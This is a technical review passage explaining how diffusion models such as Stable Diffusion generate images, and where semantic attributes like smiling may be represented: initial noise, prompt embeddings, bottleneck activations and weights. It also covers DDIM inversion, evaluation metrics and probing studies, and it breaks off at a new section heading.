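# Where diffusion models represent meaning: initial noise, prompt embeddings, bottleneck features and weights

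## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what counts as evidence about its parts

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image out of random noise by removing a little of the noise at a time. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also use a written prompt to guide this process. The same network can produce a smiling face, an old face or a street under snow. Properties such as a smile, old age or snow, which a person can name or point to in an image, are called semantic attributes, and researchers study where in the model they are represented.

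Most of the evidence about where diffusion models represent meaning comes from editing images. Researchers have changed attributes such as a smile by altering the random noise from which generation starts or the numerical form of the prompt, by adding a vector to the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes) deep inside the network, and by adjusting the network's weights. All of these edits work to some degree. But the claim that a model represents smiling in a particular place can have several meanings, and a successful edit may support the claim in one sense but not another. Distinguishing these senses requires knowing how the model makes an image.

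### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which later work builds. Training starts from real images and spoils them. Let x_0 be a clean image, written as an array of numbers, and let ε be an array of the same shape filled with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy version of the image at step t is

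x_t = √(α_t) · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t runs from 1 to the last step, T. (The symbol follows Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*; Ho and colleagues put a bar over the α.) With the 1,000 steps and the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the image enters the mixture at about 28 per cent of its original strength halfway through, and at about 0.6 per cent at the end. For practical purposes x_T is pure noise.

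The network, with weights θ, receives x_t and the step number t and returns ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the noise ε in the mixture. Each round of training draws an image, a random step and a random noise array, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between ε and the estimate. This objective has no term for smiles or snow, so anything the weights encode about faces is there because it helped the network separate noise from image.

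Generation runs the other way, from a freshly drawn x_T to a clean image. Rearranging the mixing formula turns the noise prediction into a guess at the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(α_t)

The sampler does not jump straight to this guess. It moves to a slightly less noisy image, and Song and colleagues write the move as a sum of three parts:

x_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}) · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

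The first term is the predicted clean image x̂_0, scaled to its proper strength at step t−1. The middle term, the "direction pointing to x_t", adds back most of the predicted noise at the lower level for step t−1. The last term adds fresh random noise z, and σ_t controls how much.

For example, suppose one noisy pixel has the value 1.0 and the network estimates its noise at 0.5, with α_t = 0.36, α_{t−1} = 0.64 and σ_t = 0. The predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0, which is white on a scale from −1 to 1. The pixel's value at the next step is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The weight on the predicted clean value has grown from 0.6 to 0.8, and the weight on the estimated noise has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6.

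Ho and colleagues' sampler corresponds to a particular positive σ_t. It adds new random numbers at almost every step, so the same x_T can lead to very different images. Song and colleagues set σ_t to zero at every step and named the result DDIM. It needs no retraining because only the sampling rule changes. With σ_t = 0, x_t and the network fully determine x_{t−1} at each step, so for given weights and a given list of steps, each starting noise yields exactly one image. This is why people often call the starting noise the seed.

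Song and colleagues mainly wanted faster sampling. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, DDIM achieved an FID of 13.36 in ten steps, compared with 41.07 for the noisier sampler in the same number of steps. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. For studying representation, DDIM's determinism matters more than its speed because it allows controlled experiments. If two runs share a seed and differ only in one edit, every difference between the two images comes from that edit.

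Song and colleagues also found that images generated from the same initial noise, x_T, in 20 steps and in 1,000 steps shared most of their high-level features and differed in minor details. They concluded that x_T alone appeared to be an informative encoding of the image. Running the rule backwards, from an image to a noise that regenerates it, is called DDIM inversion. It is only approximate because, as *DIA* (2025) explains, each backward step needs a network output that is not yet available and uses the output at a neighbouring image instead.

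### The network, the prompt and the compressed image

The formulas above apply to arrays of any kind, and Stable Diffusion applies them to compressed images rather than to pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image to a smaller array (the latent) and a decoder expands the latent back into an image. They then trained the diffusion model on latents, so training and sampling took far less computation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023), a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. From here on, x_0 and x_T in Stable Diffusion mean latents, and the decoder turns the final x_0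 into the visible picture.

The noise-predicting network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid of image features in steps while increasing the number of values, or channels, at each grid position, and its second half enlarges the grid again. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025), which reuses the layout of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures of factory defects, lists 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,280 channels for the four levels. With a 64-by-64 latent, the grids at these levels are 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions a side. The activations at the smallest grid are the bottleneck. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023) named them h-space and proposed them as the natural place to edit meaning.

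Information in a U-Net can bypass the bottleneck through skip connections, which carry features from the shrinking half directly to the enlarging half. *SD-Acc* (2025) describes how the network joins these features to the main path as additional channels. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) contrasts this design with older image generators, in which one compact layer determined the whole output. In Stable Diffusion, the bottleneck holds 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 values, five times as many as the latent that enters the network. A single skip connection at the top level carries 320 × 64 × 64 values, 16 times as many as the bottleneck. The bottleneck is smaller than the input in the face model studied in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), where it holds 512 × 8 × 8 values, a sixth as many as the 256-by-256-pixel input.

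Between changes of grid size, the U-Net stacks two kinds of block. A residual block applies convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours. It also takes the step number as input, because the U-Net uses the same weights at every noise level. *BK-SDM* (2023) describes an attention block as containing self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, then cross-attention, then a small feed-forward network.

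Cross-attention is where the prompt comes in. A separate text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained so that an image and a fitting caption receive similar vectors, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept it frozen during training. Its output, the prompt embedding, always has 77 rows of 768 numbers, whatever the length of the prompt. Rombach and colleagues write each cross-attention layer as

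Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each image position has a query, which is a row of Q. Each token has a key and a value, which are rows of K and V, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores every position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the tokens' values under those weights. Plotting a single token's weights across all positions gives a map over the image. In examples from *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" highlight the corresponding animals.

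Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and *P+* (2023) places only one of them at the bottleneck, the 8-by-8 grid. The prompt therefore also enters the network through 15 layers outside the bottleneck at every step. Even if adding a vector at the bottleneck reliably produces a smile, the word "smiling" in a prompt may act through other layers instead.

Sampling adds one more device. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with its condition and with an empty placeholder, so that it can make either kind of prediction; the later Stable Diffusion 1 checkpoints, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, dropped the text in 10 per cent of cases for this purpose. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

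ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

Here c is the prompt embedding, ∅ the empty prompt and s the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the change the prompt makes to the prediction. According to *Generative Models* (2026), images then match the text more closely but vary less.

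Guidance also complicates comparisons between edits, because an edit's apparent strength depends partly on the guidance scale s, which is unrelated to where the model represents the attribute. A small change to c alters only the prediction made with the prompt, and the formula multiplies that change by s. A change to the weights or the bottleneck normally alters both predictions, so much of its effect may cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

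### One function and four places to edit

With DDIM sampling, the whole procedure is one function:

image = D(G(x_T, c, Δh, θ))

G is the chain of denoising steps and D is the decoder. Δh is a list of shifts, one for each step, added to the network's activations. In an ordinary run, the shifts are zero. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* gives the version without a prompt, in which the noise and the bottleneck shifts together determine the image. The guidance scale and the list of steps also affect the image, but experimenters hold these constant.

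An edit changes one argument of G and leaves the rest alone. The four arguments differ enormously in size in Stable Diffusion 1.x:

| Place | Shape | Count of numbers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise x_T | 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 | once, at the start |
| Prompt embedding c | 77 × 768 | 59,136 | at every step, through 16 layers |
| Bottleneck shift Δh | 1,280 × 8 × 8 | 81,920 per step | at every edited step |
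| U-Net weights θ | many matrices | about 860 million | at every step, for every image |

The first three counts are products of the published shapes. The Stable Diffusion README, in a copy on Hugging Face, lists 860 million weights for the U-Net and 123 million for the text encoder. *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023) reports 2 × 1,280 × 8 × 8 values for the bottleneck, where the 2 presumably reflects the two passes that guidance requires. An edit that uses a different bottleneck shift at each of 50 steps can set 4,096,000 numbers.

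These sizes affect how surprising a successful edit should be, though they don't measure how much meaning each place holds. An optimiser that can adjust hundreds of millions of weights has far more ways to add a smile to a face than one that can change only 16,384 noise values, so its success alone is weaker evidence of how the model was organised before the edit.

Researchers who edit weights usually restrict the search for this reason among others. The common restriction is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W_0 frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

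W = W_0 + α · BA

If W_0 is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d and k. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix with r = 4, this reduces the number of trainable values from 1,638,400 to 10,240. Here α sets the LoRA's strength and is unrelated to the α_t of the noise schedule. A concept slider is a LoRA trained so that raising or lowering α strengthens or weakens one attribute.

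The bottleneck also differs from the other three places because the network computes its activations anew at every step from the noise, the prompt and the weights. A user supplies the noise and the prompt, and training supplies the weights. Schaerf likewise distinguishes weights, which stay the same across all generations, from activations, which arise when the weights are applied to a particular input. A bottleneck edit therefore overrides a value that the noise, the prompt and the weights had already determined.

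### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who writes that a model represents smiling in a certain place may have any of five claims in mind.

1. Determination: the contents of the place settle whether the image smiles, given whatever the experiment holds fixed.
2. Readability: a probe, meaning a simple predictor trained on examples, can tell from the contents of the place whether the image smiles, including for images on which nobody trained it.
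3. Control: some change to the contents of the place makes a neutral face smile.
4. A global, linear direction: one and the same vector, added to the contents of the place, makes any face smile, and a larger multiple of the vector gives a broader smile.
5. Isolation: the change leaves age, identity, background and everything else as they were.

A part of a system can show a property without controlling it, or control it while also changing other things. In a car, the speedometer shows the speed, but pushing its needle with a finger does not make the car go faster. The accelerator does control the speed, but it also changes the engine noise and fuel consumption. These distinctions are easy to see in a car because everyone knows roughly how its parts connect. Nobody has that knowledge in advance for a network with 860 million weights, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims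 for evidence of another.

In a DDIM model without a prompt, the initial noise x_T completely determines the image, including any smile. But adjusting x_T until the image fits a text description, which is the obvious way to control the result, distorts the image or makes the wrong change, according to Kwon and colleagues, who cite earlier work by Kim and Ye.

What a component determines also depends heavily on what the experiment holds fixed. Song and colleagues called x_T an informative encoding based on models without prompts, where only the noise varied between images. Schaerf, writing about text-to-image models, judges that the noise affects composition but has no semantic organisation. The two views need not conflict, because once a prompt supplies the subject of the picture, the noise determines less of the image. Schaerf's ratings rest on a handful of example images, though, and a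 systematic test could well change them.

Schaerf scores each candidate place by four properties of her own. A space is dense if every point in it gives a plausible image, smooth if neighbouring points give similar images, organised if points between two others give mixtures of their images, and relevant if changes in the space visibly change the image. The prompt embedding has high relevance, which is close to control, but on her account it lacks organisation. Halfway between the embedding for a dog and the one for an astronomer on a horse, the model produced the interior of a room. A place can therefore give strong control even when moving through it in a straight line produces unexpected images, so a few successful edits are not enough to infer a global, linear direction.

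Some of these claims do not apply to every part. The weights are the same for every image the model makes, so probing them cannot reveal which of two images shows a smile. A weight edit can therefore show control, and possibly isolation, but never readability. A prompt embedding has a similar limit when every image in an experiment uses the prompt "a photo of a face", because the embedding stays the same while the smiles vary with the seed.

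Because the image is a function of x_T, a probe powerful enough to imitate the whole denoising chain could read every attribute from the noise without error. That would show only that the probe had repeated the model's computation. Readability is informative when the probe is too simple to do this, so a report that an attribute is readable means little until the kind of probe is known.

### The measures and how they mislead

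Studies of editing tend to report the same few numbers, most commonly the change in CLIP score. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100, and indicates how well the image fits the text. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) scores the original and the edited image against a text describing the desired edit and reports the difference. A positive difference means the edited image fits the description better.

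It does not follow that the attribute itself changed. An edit for "old person" might raise the score by adding spectacles and a cardigan to an unwrinkled face. Nor are the values comparable between attributes: Gandikota and colleagues report a change of 7.60 for their "rusty" slider and 1.56 for their "sky" slider, and nobody should infer that the sky changed a fifth as much. There is also a risk of circularity. Kwon and colleagues trained their bottleneck edits on a directional version of the measure,

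loss = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

where ΔI is the change in the image's CLIP vector and ΔT the difference between the vectors for, say, "smiling face" and "face". After such training a higher CLIP score is close to guaranteed, and it says little about whether a person would see a smile. Stable Diffusion 1.x adds a milder form of the problem, since its own text encoder comes from CLIP, and a blind spot in CLIP may recur in the model under test.

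LPIPS estimates how different two images look to people by comparing their features in a trained vision network. Identical images have a distance of 0. Researchers use LPIPS to check that an edit has preserved the rest of the picture, which the CLIP score doesn't measure. Gandikota and colleagues' results for "rusty" show why both measures are needed. Their slider and Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits images through the cross-attention maps, raised the CLIP score by almost the same amount (7.60 and 7.67), but the slider's images stayed much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.25.

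Used alone, LPIPS gives a perfect score to an edit that does nothing, and it penalizes heavy snowfall more than a faint smile because snow rightly covers more of the picture. It also measures only how much the image changed, so an edit for age that slightly alters a person's apparent race could score well despite failing the isolation test in the way that matters most. The score also depends on when the edit starts. Gandikota and colleagues leave their slider off for the first steps of generation so that the unmodified model can lay out the scene, and part of their low LPIPS may come from this delay rather than from editing the weights. A fair comparison between places to edit would start all the edits at the same step.

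The usual measure of readability is probe accuracy, the share of unseen images for which the probe identifies the attribute correctly. It has to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 80 per cent of the test faces are not smiling, a probe that always outputs "not smiling" is right 80 per cent of the time without using any information from the image. An accuracy of 82 per cent would therefore be nearly worthless on those faces, though it would be impressive if the probe had to choose among four equally common attributes. The images must be unseen because a linear probe on 81,920 bottleneck values can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 training images, including a random one. Even high accuracy on unseen images may come from a correlated attribute. If most smiling faces in the data belong to women, a probe for smiling may be responding to gender.

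In user studies, people judge the edits directly. Kwon and colleagues asked 80 participants to compare their bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants saw 40 sets of images and chose between the methods on quality, on how natural the attribute change looked, and overall. For attributes that occur in the training data of a face model, they preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 94.92 per cent of choices. For attributes absent from that data, such as the look of a Pixar character, the figure was 63.13 per cent. The choice of attributes can evidently change the result by about 30 percentage points. A forced choice also produces a winner even when both edits are poor, and participants who look at one picture at a time cannot notice that an edit gives every face the same smile.

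## Initial noise and DDIM inversion

Editing a photograph through the initial noise x_T requires a noise array from which the model would regenerate that photograph, usually obtained by DDIM inversion. This inverted noise differs from the random noise the model normally starts from. An attribute that a probe finds in inverted noise may be absent from random noise, so the two need to be treated separately.

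### Running the sampler backwards

With σ_t = 0, each DDIM step computes x_{t−1} from x_t. Solving the same equation for x_t gives the step in the other direction:

x_t = √(α_t / α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + (√(1 − α_t) − √(α_t / α_{t−1}) · √(1 − α_{t−1})) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The equation is exact, but x_t also appears on the right, as the network's input. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, credit Dhariwal and Nichol with the standard way round this, which is to give the network the array already at hand:

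ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t)

Inversion then starts from the real image x_0 (in Stable Diffusion, from its latent), computes x_1, and continues until it reaches x_T.

The pixel worked through earlier shows the error this substitution can cause. It moved from 1.0 to 1.1 in one denoising step, with an estimated noise of 0.5, α_t = 0.36 and α_{t−1} = 0.64. Going back with the same noise estimate recovers the original value, 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.0. But if the network estimates the noise at 0.6 when its input is 1.1 instead of 1.0, the formula gives 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.035. The next backward step starts from this wrong value, and the network again receives the neighbouring array instead of the correct one, so both errors affect its noise estimate.

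The error at each step depends on the difference between x_t and x_{t−1}, so shorter steps reduce it. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) reports that inversion becomes accurate only with many steps, such as 1,000, and that even then, editing with a new prompt often gives poor results.

Strong guidance makes matters worse. Suppose x_t is slightly wrong, and that this shifts the prediction with the prompt by e_c and the prediction without it by e_∅. Putting both into the guidance formula, the combined prediction shifts by

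e_∅ + s · (e_c − e_∅)

If the two shifts are equal, guidance does not increase the error. Any difference between them is multiplied by the guidance scale s, which is 7.5 by default in Stable Diffusion. *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accumulated error was negligible in models without a prompt. With strong guidance, however, inversion produced visible artefacts, and the resulting noise could fall outside the Gaussian distribution.

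They therefore inverted with s = 1 and generated with s = 7.5. This keeps the noise usable, but inversion and generation now apply different functions, so even a perfect inverse at s = 1 would not regenerate the photograph at s = 7.5.

### Repairs

The repair that Mokady and colleagues proposed, null-text inversion, leaves the inverted noise alone and corrects the path that starts from it. It begins with an inversion at s = 1 and stores the whole sequence of arrays, x*_0 to x*_T. Generation then starts from x*_T with full guidance. At each step the method adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, ∅_t, by gradient descent to minimise

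‖x*_{t−1} − x_{t−1}(x̄_t, ∅_t, c)‖²

Here x̄_t is the array that generation has reached, and x_{t−1}(x̄_t, ∅_t, c) is the array one guided step later. The method then takes that step and repeats the procedure at the next one. The weights and the embedding c of the photograph's caption stay fixed, so a user can later change the caption and keep the stored ∅_t. Using a single adjusted ∅ for all steps reconstructed the photograph less well.

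Over 50 steps, the adjusted embeddings hold 50 × 59,136 = 2,956,800 numbers, about 180 times as many as x_T. Much of the photograph's detail may lie in the embeddings, so a faithful reconstruction by this method is weak evidence of what the noise contains.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) removes the optimisation. It argues that the best ∅_t makes the guided prediction equal to the prediction used during inversion, and that the caption's embedding c approximately does this. Replacing ∅ with c makes the two predictions in the guidance formula identical, so their difference is zero and the guidance scale has no effect. The forward run then matches an inversion at s = 1. Optimisation is still used, though. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to a model with adjustable style parameters, and optimises the embedding of a parameter set to zero rather than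 the empty prompt's embedding. Optimising both embeddings together gave worse results.

Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues avoid the approximation altogether by inverting the noisier sampler, the one with positive σ_t. An image from this sampler depends on x_T and on the fresh noise z_t added at each later step, and infinitely many sets of these arrays lead to the same image. To find a suitable set, the method first makes a noisy version of the photograph at every level, using the ordinary mixing formula with an independent noise draw each time. It then computes the array that would carry the sampler exactly from one version to the next:

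z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t)) / σ_t

where μ_t(x_t) is the sampler's result before it adds noise. If the sampler uses these stored arrays in place of random ones, it reproduces the photograph to machine precision.

Any sequence of arrays that ends in the photograph would reconstruct it exactly, because z_t makes up the difference between the network's own step and the next array. For editing, however, it matters how the sequence is built. Since the noise draws are independent, neighbouring noisy versions lie further apart than in ordinary sampling, and the arrays z_t must be larger to bridge the gaps. Consecutive z_t are also negatively correlated, because each noisy version is the end of one jump and the start of the next. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues argue that the larger z_t carry a stronger imprint of the photograph, so that its structure survives when the prompt changes.

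They also tested the arrays that ordinary sampling had used to generate an image. Keeping those arrays and changing the prompt altered the structure of the picture. Shifting them all sideways by 1 to 16 pixels, in an image 256 pixels wide, destroyed the picture, while the same shift did only minor damage with the edit-friendly arrays. The method works because its arrays are unlike the noise the model normally receives. Its success is therefore evidence that a photograph can be stored in a form that tolerates editing, but only weak evidence about how ordinary noise is organised.

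A further group of repairs changes the noise schedule. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Schedule Your Edit*, locate the trouble at the very start of inversion. The strength of the noise is √(1 − α_t), and its rate of change is

−α′_t / (2√(1 − α_t))

where α′_t is the rate of change of α_t. In the common schedules α_t approaches 1 at t = 0, so the denominator approaches zero and the rate grows without limit. Inversion assumes that little changes from one step to the next, and this is where the assumption is worst.

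Their replacement makes α_t fall along an S-shaped logistic curve with its midpoint 30 per cent of the way through:

α_t = 1 / (1 + e^{k(t − 0.3T)}), with k = 0.015

(The published formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the image signal grow with t.) On a scale of 1,000 steps, this curve starts at α_0 ≈ 0.989, with noise already at about 10 per cent strength. The rate stays finite because the noise doesn't start from zero. In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 1,600 images and eight kinds of edit, the new schedule preserved the original content better than the usual schedules did, without retraining.

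### How inverted noise differs from fresh noise

In fresh Gaussian noise, neighbouring values are independent and have the same variance everywhere. Staniszewski and colleagues checked whether inverted noise has these properties by generating images from noise, inverting them, and comparing the result with the original noise. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values within 8-by-8 patches. The average was about 0.04 for fresh noise. For inverted noise, it was 0.498 with DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works directly on pixels, but only 0.045 with a latent model of faces, so the size of the problem evidently varies a great deal between models.

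The inverted noise differed from fresh noise in ways that depended on the image. It varied too little, especially in plain areas such as sky. In DeepFloyd IF, its standard deviation was 0.46 in those areas and 0.72 elsewhere, compared with 1 for fresh noise. The outline of an object could also be visible in the inverted noise.

To find the cause, the researchers measured the error of each backward step separately, starting each from the correct array. Across 4,000 images and 50 steps, the error in plain areas came mostly from the first 10 per cent of inversion, which agrees with the diagnosis in *Schedule Your Edit*. A likely reason is that the network receives a nearly clean image at this point and must predict noise that is not yet there, so it predicts almost none in smooth areas such as a patch of sky.

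Their fix skips the unreliable steps by adding ordinary random noise to the image for the first few per cent of the schedule, then running DDIM inversion from there. They compared this with other methods on 2,000 images from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. Pix2Pix-Zero and ReNoise regularise the noise predictions during inversion, and DPM-Solver replaces the DDIM rule with a different numerical method. The last column of the table gives the CLIP similarity between the edited image and the old prompt, where a lower value means less of the old content remains.

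| Starting noise | Correlation | LPIPS of reconstruction | Fit to old prompt after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0.08 | – | 31.88 |
| DDIM inversion | 0.16 | 0.10 | 34.99 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.15 | 0.10 | 34.86 |
| ReNoise, 50 steps | 0.14 | 0.09 | 34.89 |
| DPM-Solver, first order | 0.09 | 0.30 | 34.81 |
| DPM-Solver, second order | 0.09 | 0.14 | 34.69 |
| First 2% of steps random | 0.14 | 0.10 | 34.32 |
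| First 4% of steps random | 0.09 | 0.14 | 33.62 |

The simpler 4 per cent version equals the second-order DPM-Solver on correlation and reconstruction and beats it only on editing. Even on editing, it closes less than half of the gap between DDIM inversion and fresh noise. Removing the correlations that this test measures evidently does not make inverted noise equivalent to fresh noise.

The difference may be larger for low-quality images. *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023) inverted 100 ImageNet photographs at full quality and after shrinking them by factors of 2, 4 and 8. The noise predicted during inversion departed further from a standard normal distribution as the photographs became more degraded.

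A probe that detects "smiling" in the inverted noise of real photographs may be picking up a faint copy of the face that inversion left behind. A study of what the initial noise determines should instead sample fresh noise, generate images from it, and relate that noise to the images.

### The image signal left at Stable Diffusion's last step

Even fresh noise does not match what Stable Diffusion received in training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, calculated the mixture at the noisiest training step:

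x_T = 0.068265 · x_0 + 0.997667 · ε

The image remains at almost 7 per cent of its strength, about eleven times as much as in the schedule of Ho and colleagues. A single value of x_T reveals little about the image, but an average over many values reveals more. A latent channel has 64 × 64 = 4,096 values, and the average of that many independent noise values is typically within about 0.016 of zero. An image whose channel average is 0.5 shifts the average of x_T by 0.034, more than twice that amount. The network can therefore estimate the image's overall brightness and colour from what looks like pure noise, and doing so lowers its training loss.

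When the model generates a new image, x_T is pure noise, and its channel averages are close to zero. The network treats these averages as it did in training, so it produces pictures of medium brightness, even for prompts such as "Solid black color". The sampler can make this worse. With ten steps, the standard DDIM implementation starts at step 901 out of 1,000, where the training inputs contained even more of the image.

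Lin, Liu and colleagues rescaled the schedule so that the signal at the last step is exactly zero, changed what the network predicts, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further. The new model could produce very dark and very bright images. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) took a simpler route by raising the maximum ratio of noise to signal to 20,000. A ratio somewhere between 136 and 317 was already enough at the model's usual image size, but the ratio in Stable Diffusion's schedule is only 14.6.

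This is a rare case in which we know why a feature of the noise has meaning. In Stable Diffusion, a shift in a channel's average has a consistent effect because the training schedule left image averages in the noise. With the rescaled schedule, the shift loses that meaning, although the starting noise has the same distribution. The first prediction is then almost the same for every seed, roughly an average of the images that fit the prompt. Differences between seeds matter only from the second step.

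### What a probe can read from a fresh seed

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, made the most direct measurements of how much a fresh seed reveals about the finished image. They start with a proposition that rules out an apparently natural measure. Let Φ_t stand for all the DDIM steps that remain from x_t onwards, and let C be a fixed classifier that gives the finished image a label Y, such as smiling or not smiling. Then

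Y = C(Φ_t(x_t))

Given x_t, no uncertainty about Y remains. In the notation of information theory, where H is uncertainty and I is mutual information, H(Y | x_t) = 0, and therefore

I(x_t; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | x_t) = H(Y)

For an attribute that half of the images have, the full mutual information is 1 bit at the seed, halfway through and at the finished image. Because it is at its maximum everywhere on the path, it cannot locate the attribute at any particular point. However, the amount of this information that a particular trained probe extracts can vary along the path.

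Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each point they examined. They generated 500,000 images from each of three models, trained respectively on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 170,000 faces from a fourth, trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA). None of the models takes a prompt. They used DDIM with 100 steps throughout. Classifiers trained on real images labelled the generated ones, and each probe received only the array at its point on the path. The test sets contained equal numbers of each label, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy for a face attribute and 10 per cent for the other datasets, which have ten classes each.

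Using only the seed, the probe predicted with 60.87 per cent accuracy whether the finished face would smile. For comparison, the researchers mixed finished images with new random noise to the same level and trained probes on the mixtures; those probes were 50.37 per cent accurate. For "male", accuracy was 58.93 per cent from the seed, and 51.07 and 51.57 per cent in two repetitions of the comparison.

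The near-chance result for the mixtures is expected at this noise level, because they contain the image at only 0.7 per cent of its strength. The comparison is more informative at intermediate levels, where both kinds of array contain a visible share of the image. At those levels, smiling was still easier to detect from the DDIM arrays, by up to 14.4 percentage points. For "male", the DDIM arrays' average advantage was about 3 points, and the mixtures did at least as well at a few noise levels.

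An accuracy of 60.87 per cent is also modest. Chen and colleagues divide the information that the probe's guesses give about the label by the total uncertainty about the label. For smiling at the seed, the ratio is 0.0362, so the probe recovers less than 4 per cent of the information about the label, even though the seed fully determines the label.

Seeds differ greatly in this respect. The researchers sorted the images into groups by how confidently the classifier had labelled them, with ten groups for CIFAR-10 and five for each face attribute, and trained probes within each group.

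| Images | Confidence of the classifier | Accuracy at the seed | Halfway | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Highest group | 47.0% | 56.9% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Lowest group | 18.1% | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| Faces, seven attributes | Highest group | 74.3–89.2% | 89.9–97.0% | 99.4–99.9% |
| Faces, seven attributes | Lowest group | 48.9–52.2% | 51.0–56.9% | 61.3–86.4% |

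Doubtful labels must explain part of the gap between confidence groups. In the lowest CIFAR-10 group, even a probe that receives the finished image agrees with the classifier only 41.4 per cent of the time. But the handwritten digits show that labels cannot explain the whole gap. From the second to the ninth confidence group, probes identify the finished digit with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, while accuracy at the seed falls steadily from 77.12 to 48.24 per cent. The digit is therefore harder to predict from some seeds than from others, even when the finished digits are equally clear.

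In one of two controls, the researchers shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels and retrained the same probes. Many probes memorised the shuffled labels of their training examples, with a median training accuracy of 95.14 per cent, but accuracy on unseen examples was 10.03 per cent, which is chance level. The original results therefore did not come from memorisation.

The other control kept the seeds and the network for handwritten digits and changed only the sampling rule, from DDIM to the version that adds fresh noise at every step. Under DDIM, the average accuracy of predicting the digit from the seed had reached 84.19 per cent for the most confidently classified group. It dropped to between 9.78 and 10.18 per cent in every combination of training and test group when fresh noise was added, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

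It is less clear how simple the relation between the seed and the label is. The probes for photographs and faces were 18-layer convolutional networks, which can learn complicated functions. On the digits, linear discriminant analysis also identified the label from the seed, with 91.91 per cent accuracy in the most confident group and 65.63 per cent in the least confident. That would suggest a largely linear relation, at least for small pictures of digits, but Chen and colleagues report these figures to supplement a visualisation, not as part of their held-out tests.

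The results also come from models without prompts and from images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues warn against counting the seven face attributes as independent confirmations because the attributes overlap heavily. For example, the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup agree on 93.72 per cent of the generated faces. The confidence scores come from the finished images, so they cannot be used to find a readable seed before the image is generated.

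### Seeds under a prompt

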